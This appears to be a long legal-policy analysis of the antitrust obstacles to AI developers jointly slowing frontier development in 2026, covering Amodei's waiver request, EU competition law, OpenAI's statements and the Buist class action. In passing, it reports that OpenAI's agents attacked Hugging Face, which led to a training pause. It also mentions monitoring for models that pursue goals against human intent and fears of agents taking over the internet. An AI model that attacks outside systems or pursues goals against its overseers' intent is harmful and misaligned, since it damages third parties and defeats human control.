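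A conversation between rivals is not illegal in itself, but it can be used against them in court. Suppose two AI companies meet to discuss how fast their models are improving, and each delays a release the following month. Even if each decided alone, a plaintiff would point to the meeting as evidence of an agreement, and the companies would have to spend years and a great deal of money showing otherwise. A waiver for talks would deal with this problem.

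The waiver would not obviously protect the result of the talks. Amodei wanted limits on the pace of progress, and somebody would have to impose them. Perhaps he expected the companies to work out the limits together and the government to make them binding. Permission to talk would then be enough, and "narrow" would be a fair description. He may instead have wanted the waiver to protect a binding agreement between the companies. That would be a much larger request, because it would suspend the ban on agreements to restrict output for some of the most valuable companies in the world.

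The request was also vague about the law in three respects.

Amodei did not say which antitrust rule he feared. The rules on exchanging information would be relevant to talks, and the per se rule would be relevant to an agreed limit. These two problems call for different remedies.

Amodei did not name a likely plaintiff. In his March article for *Lawfare*, Felstead wrote that developers fear scrutiny from the Justice Department or the FTC. Amodei addressed his request to Washington, which suggests that he had the same enforcers in mind. But four consumers were the first to sue, six days after he published the essay, and permission from the executive branch would not have stopped them.

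Amodei also did not say what legal form the waiver would take. US law has no general procedure by which an official can waive section 1 for a group of companies. A business review letter would fit the word "permit", but it would leave private plaintiffs and the states free to sue. A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act would protect companies better, but it fits badly with his remark that governments need not take part, because officials call and chair the meetings at which companies draw up such an agreement. A new statute would fit his request most closely. Under the bill that Schiff and Banks had introduced in July, companies could discuss security risks without notifying the Justice Department. It is unclear whether Amodei had this bill in mind.

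Anthropic's 2023 comment asked regulators to explain the existing antitrust rules on safety standards. Amodei's 2026 request went further by asking the government to relax them, but it was hardly more precise about the law.

The companies cooperated without a waiver. According to Stan, OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed within three days of the essay that his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Either existing law allowed at least some safety conversations, or the companies had decided to accept the legal risk. The law may still have hindered cooperation, since lawyers may have kept the most useful subjects off the agenda.

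### The interviews

Amodei promoted the essay on television that weekend. In an interview with Jo Ling Kent for *CBS Sunday Morning*, he said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Another CBS News report quoted him calling the exponential growth of AI a "warning sign that we need to slow down". In a clip CBS News released the day before the broadcast, he encouraged the industry to cooperate on safeguards and called for competitors to agree to third-party evaluators.

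CBS's headlines and summaries focused on danger and outside checks, and none of them mentions antitrust law. That is unsurprising for a general audience, but it suggests that neither CBS nor Amodei treated the waiver as the most important part of the plan.

Amodei had described the same need for joint action in June without mentioning the legal problem, which he raised in his September essay. When ABC News asked him about Anthropic's conditional pledge to pause, he replied that countries and AI labs would all have to agree to a pause, according to 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*.

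In August, Amodei had replied on X to people who suspected that Anthropic wanted regulation for its own benefit (Fortune, 2026). He called the question complicated and said the answer depended on what the regulation contained. He wrote that Anthropic tried very hard to make proposals that would slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or spending. In September, people raised the same suspicion about an antitrust waiver, to which his August reply was harder to apply.

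### The gap in Europe

A US waiver would not protect the companies in Europe, where they sell the same models. If two developers agree in California to delay a model, the delay also affects European customers, so EU competition law can apply to the agreement. Amodei's plan covers developers in all democratic countries, so it needed an answer from more than one competition authority.

The EU's counterpart to section 1 is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It bans agreements between businesses that restrict competition, including agreements that limit or control "technical development". A promise among developers to improve their models more slowly fits that description almost exactly.

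The article also contains an exception. An agreement is lawful if it meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- It gives consumers a fair share of the benefit.
- It imposes no restriction that the benefit does not require.
- It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

Companies could once find out in advance whether they qualified by notifying the European Commission, the EU's executive, which could grant an individual exemption. Regulation 1/2003 abolished that system from 1 May 2004, mainly because the Commission was spending too much time on harmless agreements. Companies now have to assess their own agreements. They learn whether they were right only if an authority or a court later examines them, and the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide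 turnover.

Constantin concluded that Europe had no waiver to grant, and noted that nobody had asked for one. This is right about formal exemptions but slightly too pessimistic. The Commission can still give a company informal guidance on a new question, although its view does not bind the courts. It can also declare, on its own initiative and in the public interest, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement. Companies have no right to such a declaration, and the Commission has almost never used this power.

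The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors come closest to offering a safe harbour. They describe sustainability standards that the Commission is unlikely to challenge. Such a standard must be open to every competitor that wants to join and leave participants free to go further. It must also either avoid a significant rise in price or fall in quality, or involve companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. A group of leading AI developers would probably exceed that share, and an agreed delay would withhold better products, which is hard to distinguish from a fall in quality. A developer could argue that preventing an AI disaster promotes sustainable development, but the Commission wrote the guidance with matters such as pollution, working conditions and animal welfare in mind.

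European law is more favorable to a slowdown than US law in one respect. Any agreement, however restrictive, can in principle be tested against the four conditions for an exemption, so the companies could at least present evidence of a benefit, which the American per se rule would not allow. The last condition would be the hardest to meet, because a pause works only if nearly every frontier developer joins it, and that would leave little competition in the speed of progress.

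The Commission would probably not have been sympathetic to the companies anyway. Law360 reported in September that the EU's antitrust chief thought competition helped reduce the risks of AI.

### Slowing down alone and agreeing to slow down

David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, replied that the companies were already free to slow down. Fortune's August article covered his earlier complaint that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues.

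Sacks was right that a single company could slow down on its own, as the training pauses that summer had shown. But Amodei was asking whether several rivals could slow down together, and antitrust law is much more restrictive about that.

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* had already treated these two questions separately, and an answer about its voluntary version gives no information about its contractual one.

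Supporters of a waiver can also blur this distinction. If an executive says the industry cannot slow down without antitrust relief, a listener may conclude that the law forces each company to race. Amodei's essay avoids this fairly well, because it presents the evaluators as a step Anthropic would take alone and seeks government support only for coordination.

Sacks's point still raises a fair question about priorities. Someone who thought, as Amodei did, that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year could be expected to slow down first and argue about the law later. The best reply is that a lone slowdown might achieve little, because customers would move to a competitor, which would reach the dangerous capabilities at about the same time. Anthropic would then have less money for safety research and less influence over everyone else. This is a serious argument, but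 it is about competition, not the law. An exemption would make a joint slowdown safer for the companies but would not change the drawbacks of a lone one.

Some conduct falls between these two cases. Each company might independently decide to slow down after seeing that the others had done so. Embedded evaluators who publish their findings would make this easier, since one company could learn from a public report whether another had really slowed down. The legal risk is greater if the evaluators carry private assurances between companies, or if one team of evaluators tells all the companies when to stop, because a court could then find an agreement even though the companies never met.

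### The administration's answer

Trump rejected the slowdown within days. *Dario Is Right*, a newsletter post (Grech, 2026), recounts that he first dismissed it while visiting Ireland. He said it would give China a competitive advantage and blamed unnamed "negative forces". On 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

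The objection about China is the substantial one. Amodei had made much the same argument in January. In his September plan, he tries to answer it by adding coordination with authoritarian governments and aiming to preserve the American lead. That works only if the lead is longer than the slowdown, and he was hoping for a year or two. The plan also has the United States maintain export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips, while it pursues coordination.

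Trump's answer also did not address the legal question. He thought a slowdown would be harmful, so he had no reason to consider how companies might lawfully arrange one.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His suspicion is reasonable, because both requests could suit the largest companies. Complying with regulation can be expensive for newcomers, and an exemption would let established companies stop competing in some respects.

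But the two requests are compatible, because an exemption could cover the years that Congress may need to pass a safety law. The companies could make this reply more convincing by asking for an exemption that expires when the regulation takes effect. Ferguson could also help without granting any exemption. The FTC had been considering new guidance on cooperation between competitors since February, and it could at least have added a few paragraphs telling the companies which safety talks it did not object to.

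Whether the administration's "moat-digging" charge, which Law360 reported in October, is fair depends on what the companies agree to. A limit on only the most advanced models would seem to help smaller developers, who could use the time to catch up. Amodei defended Anthropic's regulatory proposals with the same argument in August. But the limit would also apply to any developer that reached the frontier, so a challenger could catch up with Anthropic but not overtake it, and the leading companies would keep their positions while spending less. A shared safety standard could shut out newcomers more directly if it required expensive tests.

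If Amodei wanted only permission to talk, the accusation was premature, since talks alone would not keep a competitor out of the market. But if the companies wanted an exemption broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown, as Law360 reported, the administration had a legitimate concern, which the companies could have reduced by publishing the wording they wanted.

The administration was more receptive to the rest of the plan. Amodei wrote in November that the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that its Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended industry-wide measures similar to embedded evaluators. He reported no comparable help with coordination between rival companies, the only one of his three steps that needed legal relief.

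### Critics who doubted the companies' motives

The sharpest criticism from outside government came from Hanley and Rao (2026) in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, an article in the political magazine *Washington Monthly*. They called the request for an exemption a ruse and proposed a different structure for safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

Like Hanley and Rao, Miller saw some room for joint safety work without a waiver. Under existing law, the companies could discuss testing methods at much lower antitrust risk if they had an outside body run the meetings, kept release dates and business plans off the agenda, sent safety researchers instead of product managers, and published a record of what they discussed.

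Still, "ruse" is too strong a word for the evidence. By the time the article appeared, four consumers had sued the companies for agreeing to slow down, so the legal risk was real. Precautions at meetings would not have removed that risk, because they make an innocent conversation easier to defend but do not make it lawful for rivals to agree to limit their progress. The companies could have a legal problem and also a commercial interest in having it solved.

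In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, had been profitable for two quarters in a row, and was telling investors that it could eventually address a market worth $30 trillion. A company that is ahead has more to gain from a general slowdown than one that is trying to catch up.

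In a newsletter post about the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. He also criticised the comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks listen to their supervisors because the government can punish them, a power METR does not have.

Amodei can answer part of this criticism, because he had asked governments to require other developers to accept evaluators and so was not proposing that the industry regulate itself indefinitely. The criticism applies much better to the waiver. If governments permit the talks but do not take part, nobody at them represents customers, smaller competitors or the public. A more cautious design would put an official in the meetings with the power to end them. This is roughly how the Defense Production Act works, and it would have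 answered some of Ferguson's doubts.

In the *New Republic* article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to deny that AI needed regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, had made a different argument in June, before either company asked for relief. He thought Anthropic's own conduct weakened the case for an exemption. A company's record is a fair reason to doubt its motives, but a weaker reason to refuse an exemption that would cover every developer that met the conditions. Congress can also address that doubt in the statute, as the senators' bill does by making the companies prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety.

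### The antitrust experts

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts about a hypothetical agreement among rival developers to slow down or coordinate their releases for safety. It asked whether this would be ordinary cooperation that helps competition or would need special protection from the law. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

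The Chamber, a business lobby, asked its contributors to choose between two positions. One was that no exemption is needed because existing principles can already distinguish genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation from other cooperation. An expert could choose this position and still think that an agreed slowdown by the companies would be illegal, since the existing principles might prohibit it.

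The question also covers both slowing and coordinating. Companies that coordinate a rollout might do no more than tell the same security firms about a dangerous capability before releasing their models, whereas companies that agree to slow down keep a product from everyone. Guidance would help companies that coordinate much more than companies that agree to slow down.

There is still a good case against an exemption. Congress would be writing it for a few very large companies, based on dangers that those companies understand better than anyone else involved. Exemptions are also hard to repeal once an industry depends on them, while an enforcer can change guidance much more easily if the companies abuse it. Amodei's side can reply that guidance is too easy to withdraw, because two rivals are unlikely to sign a year-long commitment if the protection for it could disappear after a change of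 leadership at the FTC.

In June, Felstead had argued that antitrust law might prevent the kind of verified pause Anthropic had described, which gave the companies better support than most of these experts did in November. He and the Chamber's contributors disagree less than they seem to, because his warning concerned a binding pause, while their confidence in existing law is most convincing for narrower projects.

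### The second essay

Amodei summarised his plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but described the coordination step differently. In September he had written of companies coordinating with one another, with government support where the law made that difficult. Now he wrote that "democratic governments and industry" should work together to govern the pace of AI.

He proposed legislation based on five principles:

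- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- Developers would pace the frontier.

Antitrust relief is not one of the five. A legal speed limit would largely remove the need for it, since every developer would have to obey the same rule without negotiating it with competitors. The limit would also meet Karpf's objection, because the government could punish a company that broke it.

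The change brought Amodei back towards his position in June, when he wanted the government to restrain dangerous models and did not mention antitrust law. In June he had asked for tests and the power to block a model, but in November he also wanted the law to control the speed of development. He still rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

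Anthropic also began to follow parts of the proposed framework voluntarily, which required no waiver because it was acting alone. Amodei said the company hoped to formalise these measures over time. He wrote that it had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

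## OpenAI's decision to go ahead without an exemption, and what other developers said

Three days after Amodei asked for a waiver, OpenAI said it did not need one for the safety work it was already doing with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Earlier that month, it had asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown would break antitrust law.

Before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI was open to slowing its development, "potentially alongside other labs". The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) reported the remark on 11 September, citing Bloomberg. Days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing.

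### Altman's statements

Altman replied to Amodei on X on 12 September, the day the essay came out. His reply, which the blogger Manton Reece (2026) copied into a post, didn't mention antitrust law. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote, adding that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. He called outside evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and promised that OpenAI would have them too.

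Altman did so two days later, in a longer series of posts. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow down AI* that Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but did not believe "we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting "the work of providing this confidence".

The last words narrow the statement. Altman had just written that the public deserved to be confident that American AI companies would act responsibly, according to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He was therefore saying that OpenAI could begin to earn that confidence without new law, not that rivals could lawfully agree to slow down.

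### What OpenAI could do alone

Most of what Altman described needs no agreement with a competitor.

- OpenAI now writes "explicit safety cases" before large training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to go ahead. Altman thought that the industry's older safety policies had concentrated on releasing finished models and had paid too little attention to what happens during development.
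- OpenAI would give outside evaluators access, as Anthropic had promised to do.
- OpenAI already monitored everything its Astra model did in development, including its written reasoning, and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. Lehane described both measures in his essay of 9 September.
- OpenAI could also delay its own training, and had done so that summer. According to OpenAI's *When progress requires pacing*, an item in its August newsletter, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was about to release. Reinforcement learning is a training method that uses feedback to improve a model's behaviour. OpenAI also put its largest planned run of this kind on hold while smaller ones continued.

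Altman accepted that these measures would make OpenAI go more slowly than it otherwise could, though he wrote that pacing did not mean stopping. He thought this was worthwhile. From January to August, executives had mostly given competition as the reason no company could slow down alone. Altman now said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", although he didn't say how far OpenAI was willing to fall behind.

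He also hoped that other developers would build on OpenAI's safety cases, which each of them could do independently.

### What it wanted to do with other developers

Altman wrote that shared standards for misalignment and monitoring would "lead to better outcomes". Lehane had gone further five days earlier, promising that OpenAI would work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". So the company had publicly committed to joint work the day before Wired reported its question to Congress.

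The legal risk depends on which standards Lehane meant. He thought the most urgent place to start was for developers to monitor for models that pursue a goal in ways that violate human intent. A shared monitoring method would not keep any product off the market, so the antitrust risk would be low.

But he also wanted shared standards on "when development should slow or stop". As with Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pause, the antitrust risk would depend on whether each developer decided for itself to follow the standards or promised the others that it would. Lehane may have expected governments to set these standards, since he also asked them to establish "shared safety bars" for slowing or stopping. He did not mention antitrust law in the essay.

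### What Lehane disclosed

Lehane told reporters in Washington on 15 September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. The fullest account is in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. He said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver for the three companies to do this. "It's better to try to work together to prioritize safety," he said. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions.

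"Several weeks" suggests that the talks began around August, after the Hugging Face break-in and the staff statement. Lehane named only the three companies, not SpaceXAI, Microsoft or Meta.

He named no subject other than safety. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* (2026) lists "standards body" among its keywords, which fits Lehane's essay but is weak evidence of what the companies discussed. Reports of the briefing mention no legal safeguards, such as lawyers at the meetings, a neutral chair or a written agenda. It is also unclear whether the companies were using the Frontier Model Forum, whose 2025 agreement limits what members may exchange and how they may use it.

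Lehane based his legal argument on precedent, saying that companies had often helped one another on safety and giving the airlines as an example. Yildirim (2026) explained in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that airlines may share sensitive information for safety purposes.

The example supports him on sharing information, since an airline that warns its rivals about a faulty part makes everyone's flights safer without anyone flying less. But it works against him on a slowdown. When US airlines need to discuss cutting flights at a badly congested airport, a federal statute provides for a meeting chaired by the head of the Federal Aviation Administration. Congress evidently did not think airlines should settle such cuts among themselves.

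### How this fits with the question to Congress

OpenAI had asked about an industry-wide slowdown, while Lehane spoke about coordination on safety. Antitrust law treats the two very differently, so both positions can be right. But OpenAI had made the distinction less clear by including rules on when to slow down among the safety standards it wanted developers to share.

Lehane's disagreement with Amodei is harder to explain away. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) noted that Amodei mentioned the waiver in a footnote, in connection with voluntary industry standards to accompany regulation. According to Yildirim, Amodei wanted the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation and warned of possible antitrust problems if it did not. Three days later, OpenAI said that no waiver was necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI were in the same talks but gave the public different accounts of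 the law.

The most likely explanation is that the talks had kept to subjects with fairly low antitrust risk. Altman and Lehane both emphasised monitoring and misalignment, and Lehane's airline example is about sharing information. Companies can discuss how to detect a misbehaving model without mentioning release dates. This explanation is uncertain because nobody has published an agenda, and OpenAI's management was considering a joint slowdown in the same week.

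OpenAI's lawyers may also have thought the remaining risk worth taking, though there is no public evidence of their advice. If they expected trouble, it is odd that they let Lehane announce weeks of private talks between rivals just after the chief executives of all three companies had publicly backed slower development. Such an announcement can help a plaintiff, and four subscribers sued three days later. Lehane may have been more relaxed because an exemption seemed to be coming. Claims Journal quoted a person familiar with the matter as saying that the Banks and Schiff proposal was already in the annual defence bill. Two days later, Semafor reported that negotiators had dropped it.

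OpenAI also had a political reason to say that it needed no exemption, since this distanced it from an unpopular request. Trump had attacked the slowdown the day before the briefing, and FTC chairman Ferguson said on the day of the briefing that he was suspicious of an exemption. Yildirim reported that Attorney General Todd Blanche, whose department could have reviewed a proposed agreement, told Bloomberg that he did not want to prejudge an exemption before consulting the rest of the administration.

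Critics could conclude, more simply, that the companies had exaggerated the obstacle. Hanley and Rao called the request for an exemption a ruse, and Yildirim reported that some experts thought the 2014 statement on cybersecurity already covered the proposed cooperation. Lehane's disclosure is good evidence that the companies exaggerated the obstacle to talks and common standards, since three of the largest developers had worked together for weeks without the guidance Anthropic had wanted in 2023. It also casts some doubt on the Just Security article's claim that lawyers often keep researchers from contacting other companies, although senior executives may be able to hold meetings that their researchers cannot.

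The disclosure says much less about an agreed slowdown, which nobody at OpenAI claimed would be lawful.

### Other companies

Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei by the evening of 12 September, according to Parekh. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, followed with a post welcoming "deliberate pacing" for the sake of alignment, Kanchwala reported. None of the three seems to have mentioned antitrust law.

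Hassabis had the clearest reason to do so because his company was in the talks. He had suggested in February that no company could slow down without regulators, and Yildirim linked Amodei's idea of a standards body to an essay by Hassabis on a framework for frontier AI. Google had publicly supported antitrust relief by endorsing the July bill, but that support concerned threat intelligence and standards.

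Meta seems to have taken no public position on the plan that week, although the chief scientist of its AI division had signed the July staff statement.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed with the others. Developers train their models on Nvidia's chips, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales. He told CBS News that the United States should move "as fast as we can", though not by releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. He put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasted this with his advice a few weeks earlier that developers should pace themselves if they felt out of control.

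The two remarks are compatible because Huang was content for a worried company to slow down but did not want the whole country to do so. He does not appear to have mentioned antitrust law.

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, made antitrust his main point. He wrote that "oligopolies" were asking to bend the competition rules so they could dictate terms to everyone else, and called the plan "a cartel by another name", Yildirim reported. Cohere competes with the companies he was criticising and would have to accept any standard they wrote, so he had a stake in the outcome, but he was also one of the people antitrust law exists to protect. His objection applies less well to OpenAI's stated policy, because Lehane wanted safety rules to cover only the few best-funded developers and to exempt start-ups.

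### From September to December

Altman sounded more relaxed within days. On 15 September he told the Dreamforce conference in San Francisco that he was "very confident" in the industry's ability to develop AI safely, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Sam Altman 'Confident' Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026). A company with that confidence has less need of an antitrust exemption or a slowdown.

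In October, Law360 reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption to coordinate a slowdown. It is unclear whether OpenAI was one of them. If it was, the company still thought it needed legal protection to coordinate a slowdown, and Lehane's remark had covered only the safer work.

In November, OpenAI kept Altman's promise about evaluators when it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works inside the company within an agreed scope. METR now has staff inside both OpenAI and Anthropic.

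OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not seem to have published anything by 5 December about what their talks covered or whether they were continuing. The companies had good reason to say less once subscribers had quoted the executives' remarks in a complaint.

On 1 December, Webindia123's *I love people more* (2026) reported that Altman also wanted evolving limits on how much smarter than humans AI systems may become, with further advances depending on stronger safety measures. It is unclear whether governments or the developers themselves would set the limits, and the antitrust risk depends on that.

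## The lawsuit built on the companies' statements

On 18 September 2026, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Three days earlier, Lehane had said OpenAI needed no antitrust waiver to work on safety with its competitors. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, relies on public statements by the companies' executives, including their remarks about antitrust law.

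### What the plaintiffs claim

The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paid subscribers to those services nationwide. They allege that the four companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. Stan reported that the plaintiffs want treble damages, a court order against the alleged conduct and a jury trial.

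A cartel usually raises prices or limits output. These plaintiffs say their subscriptions lose value because the underlying models will improve more slowly than they would have under competition. In effect, they treat improvement as the output the companies are limiting. If a judge accepted the comparison, the per se rule could apply, and the companies could not defend a slowdown by showing that it made people safer.

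A claim of this type has an American precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four main US carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled that year, so no court decided whether the arrangement was illegal. The carmakers had allegedly held back a technology that protected the public. The AI companies would say that they are holding back a dangerous one, but that difference might not help them under *Professional Engineers*.

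If the judge applied the rule of reason instead, the plaintiffs would normally have to define a market and show that the companies have power in it. Journalists have said little about how the *Buist* plaintiffs define theirs. In *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation*, a 2025 complaint, ChatGPT subscribers alleged a separate market for consumer generative AI. They argued that the cost of computing power still keeps newcomers out, though the Chinese developer DeepSeek had weakened that barrier. The *Buist* plaintiffs could use a similar definition. The companies would reply that subscribers unhappy with slow progress can switch to a Chinese model.

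### How the plaintiffs use the executives' words

The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". According to Stan, all their factual sources are executives' public statements or press reports. They cite no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. Their argument has four steps:

1. The plaintiffs say coordination began to take shape in July, when senior employees of several AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement.
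2. On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down together. The plaintiffs treat his essay as an offer.
3. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day, which the plaintiffs treat as acceptance.
4. On 14 September, Altman wrote that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption, and the next day Lehane disclosed the talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The plaintiffs treat this as confirmation.

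The plaintiffs then cite the request for a waiver as evidence of what the companies knew. They point out that no such waiver exists, Congress has passed no exemption and no agency ordered the companies to slow down. They argue that the companies would not have asked whether their conduct was lawful unless they understood it as coordination, and that going ahead anyway shows intent.

A civil plaintiff does not have to prove that a company knew it was breaking the law, so the companies' awareness of the risk matters mainly as evidence that they had an agreement. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who ask for permission often have not yet done what they are asking about.

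The plaintiffs' point about OpenAI is stronger. OpenAI asked members of Congress about an industry-wide slowdown around 10 September, when by Lehane's account it had already been working with two competitors for weeks. But it may have asked because the companies had not agreed to slow down.

Stan also noted that the plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. This makes sense if the judge follows *Professional Engineers*, because whether the danger is real would then not matter. It also means the plaintiffs don't have to prove that executives who have warned about AI for years are lying. However, if each company sincerely believes that its next model could be dangerous, it has its own reason to slow down, and a judge has less need to infer an agreement.

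### An agreement or a shared opinion

The complaint first has to satisfy *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which telephone and internet subscribers also sued four companies. They alleged that the companies, all regional telephone providers, had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. Their main evidence was that none had seriously tried to enter another's territory.

The Supreme Court ruled against the customers by seven votes to two. Rivals may reach the same decision independently, so parallel conduct alone does not show an agreement. A plaintiff has to state facts that, if true, make an agreement plausible and not merely conceivable. The Court wanted judges to apply this test before the two sides exchange documents, because that stage costs so much that a company may settle a weak case to avoid it.

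The customers in *Twombly* also relied on an executive's public remark. The chief executive of Qwest, one of the four companies, had told a newspaper that competing in another company's territory might make a quick dollar but "doesn't make it right". The majority read the whole article, found that he had also given business reasons for staying out, and did not accept the remark as a sign of a conspiracy. The AI companies can likewise ask the judge to read Amodei's essay and Altman's posts in full. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei, but then mostly described what OpenAI would do by itself.

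An older case helps the plaintiffs more. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients. The letter asked them to impose conditions on rival cinemas, including a minimum ticket price. The Court held that competitors can form an illegal conspiracy by accepting an invitation to join a plan that restrains trade, even without agreeing beforehand. Amodei's essay was public, so each developer knew that the others had received the same proposal.

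But the distributors had largely done what the letter asked, which proved that they had accepted. In *Buist*, only six days passed between the essay and the lawsuit. The clearest slowdowns before then were the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. OpenAI paused after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which explains the pause even if there was no agreement. Anthropic went on to release Claude Fable 5.2 in November, although the plaintiffs could argue that it would otherwise have come out sooner.

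Federal judges in California must also follow the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, which has been strict about such claims. In 2022 it upheld the dismissal of a suit by buyers who alleged that Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix had agreed to limit the supply of memory chips. The buyers cited executives' public remarks about restraining output, among other things.

The plaintiffs' best answer comes from the companies' own explanations. Courts are more willing to infer an agreement when a company does something that would hurt it unless its rivals did the same. From January to August, executives said repeatedly that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. If several of them then slowed down at about the same time, the plaintiffs could quote those explanations as evidence that none would have slowed down without assurances from the others.

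*The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) presents an assessment of the case written by the AI model ChatGPT-5.6. As further evidence, it mentions the plaintiffs' allegation that a working group had existed since July and an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expected companies to slow down voluntarily until there were common safety thresholds. It concludes that the plaintiffs have a respectable argument for getting access to the companies' documents, but have not proved an illegal agreement. The assessment carries less weight than an antitrust lawyer's opinion, but its conclusion seems right for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because Lehane confirmed that they had been in contact.

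The case against SpaceXAI is much weaker. Lehane did not name it as a participant in the talks, so the main public evidence is that Musk agreed with Amodei. Microsoft's chief executive also welcomed slower development, but the plaintiffs did not sue Microsoft.

### Asking the government for a change in the law

Companies do not normally break antitrust law by asking the government for something, even if they ask together and hope to gain at a competitor's expense. This rule is called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. The Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to the campaign, partly because lawmakers need to hear what people want and partly because the Constitution protects the right to petition. *United Mine Workers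 v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same protection to requests made to executive officials.

OpenAI's question to Congress and Amodei's request for a waiver therefore cannot be violations in themselves. There is a strong case that the July statement is protected too, because its signatories were asking the US government to support an international effort. The plaintiffs seem to accept this. Huamani reported that they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

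Congress may not grant the companies an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had recently told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

The doctrine also leaves the companies exposed in three ways.

- A request can still be evidence. In *Pennington*, the Court said a trial judge may admit evidence of protected lobbying if it helps to show the purpose and character of other conduct. The plaintiffs can therefore quote Amodei's waiver request, provided that they base their claim on something else the companies did.
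- The doctrine does not cover a restraint that companies impose themselves to influence the government. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, D.C., jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The Court held that the boycott was illegal, although its purpose was to change the law. If AI developers withheld new models together until Congress passed a safety law, they would have the same problem.
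- It does not protect every private standard that governments might later adopt. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies packed a meeting of a private standards association to keep plastic conduit for electrical wiring out of its model code. Many state and local governments routinely adopted that code, but the Court still allowed the plastic manufacturer's claim. AI developers who agreed on a shared limit and hoped that Congress would copy it could not count on the doctrine either.

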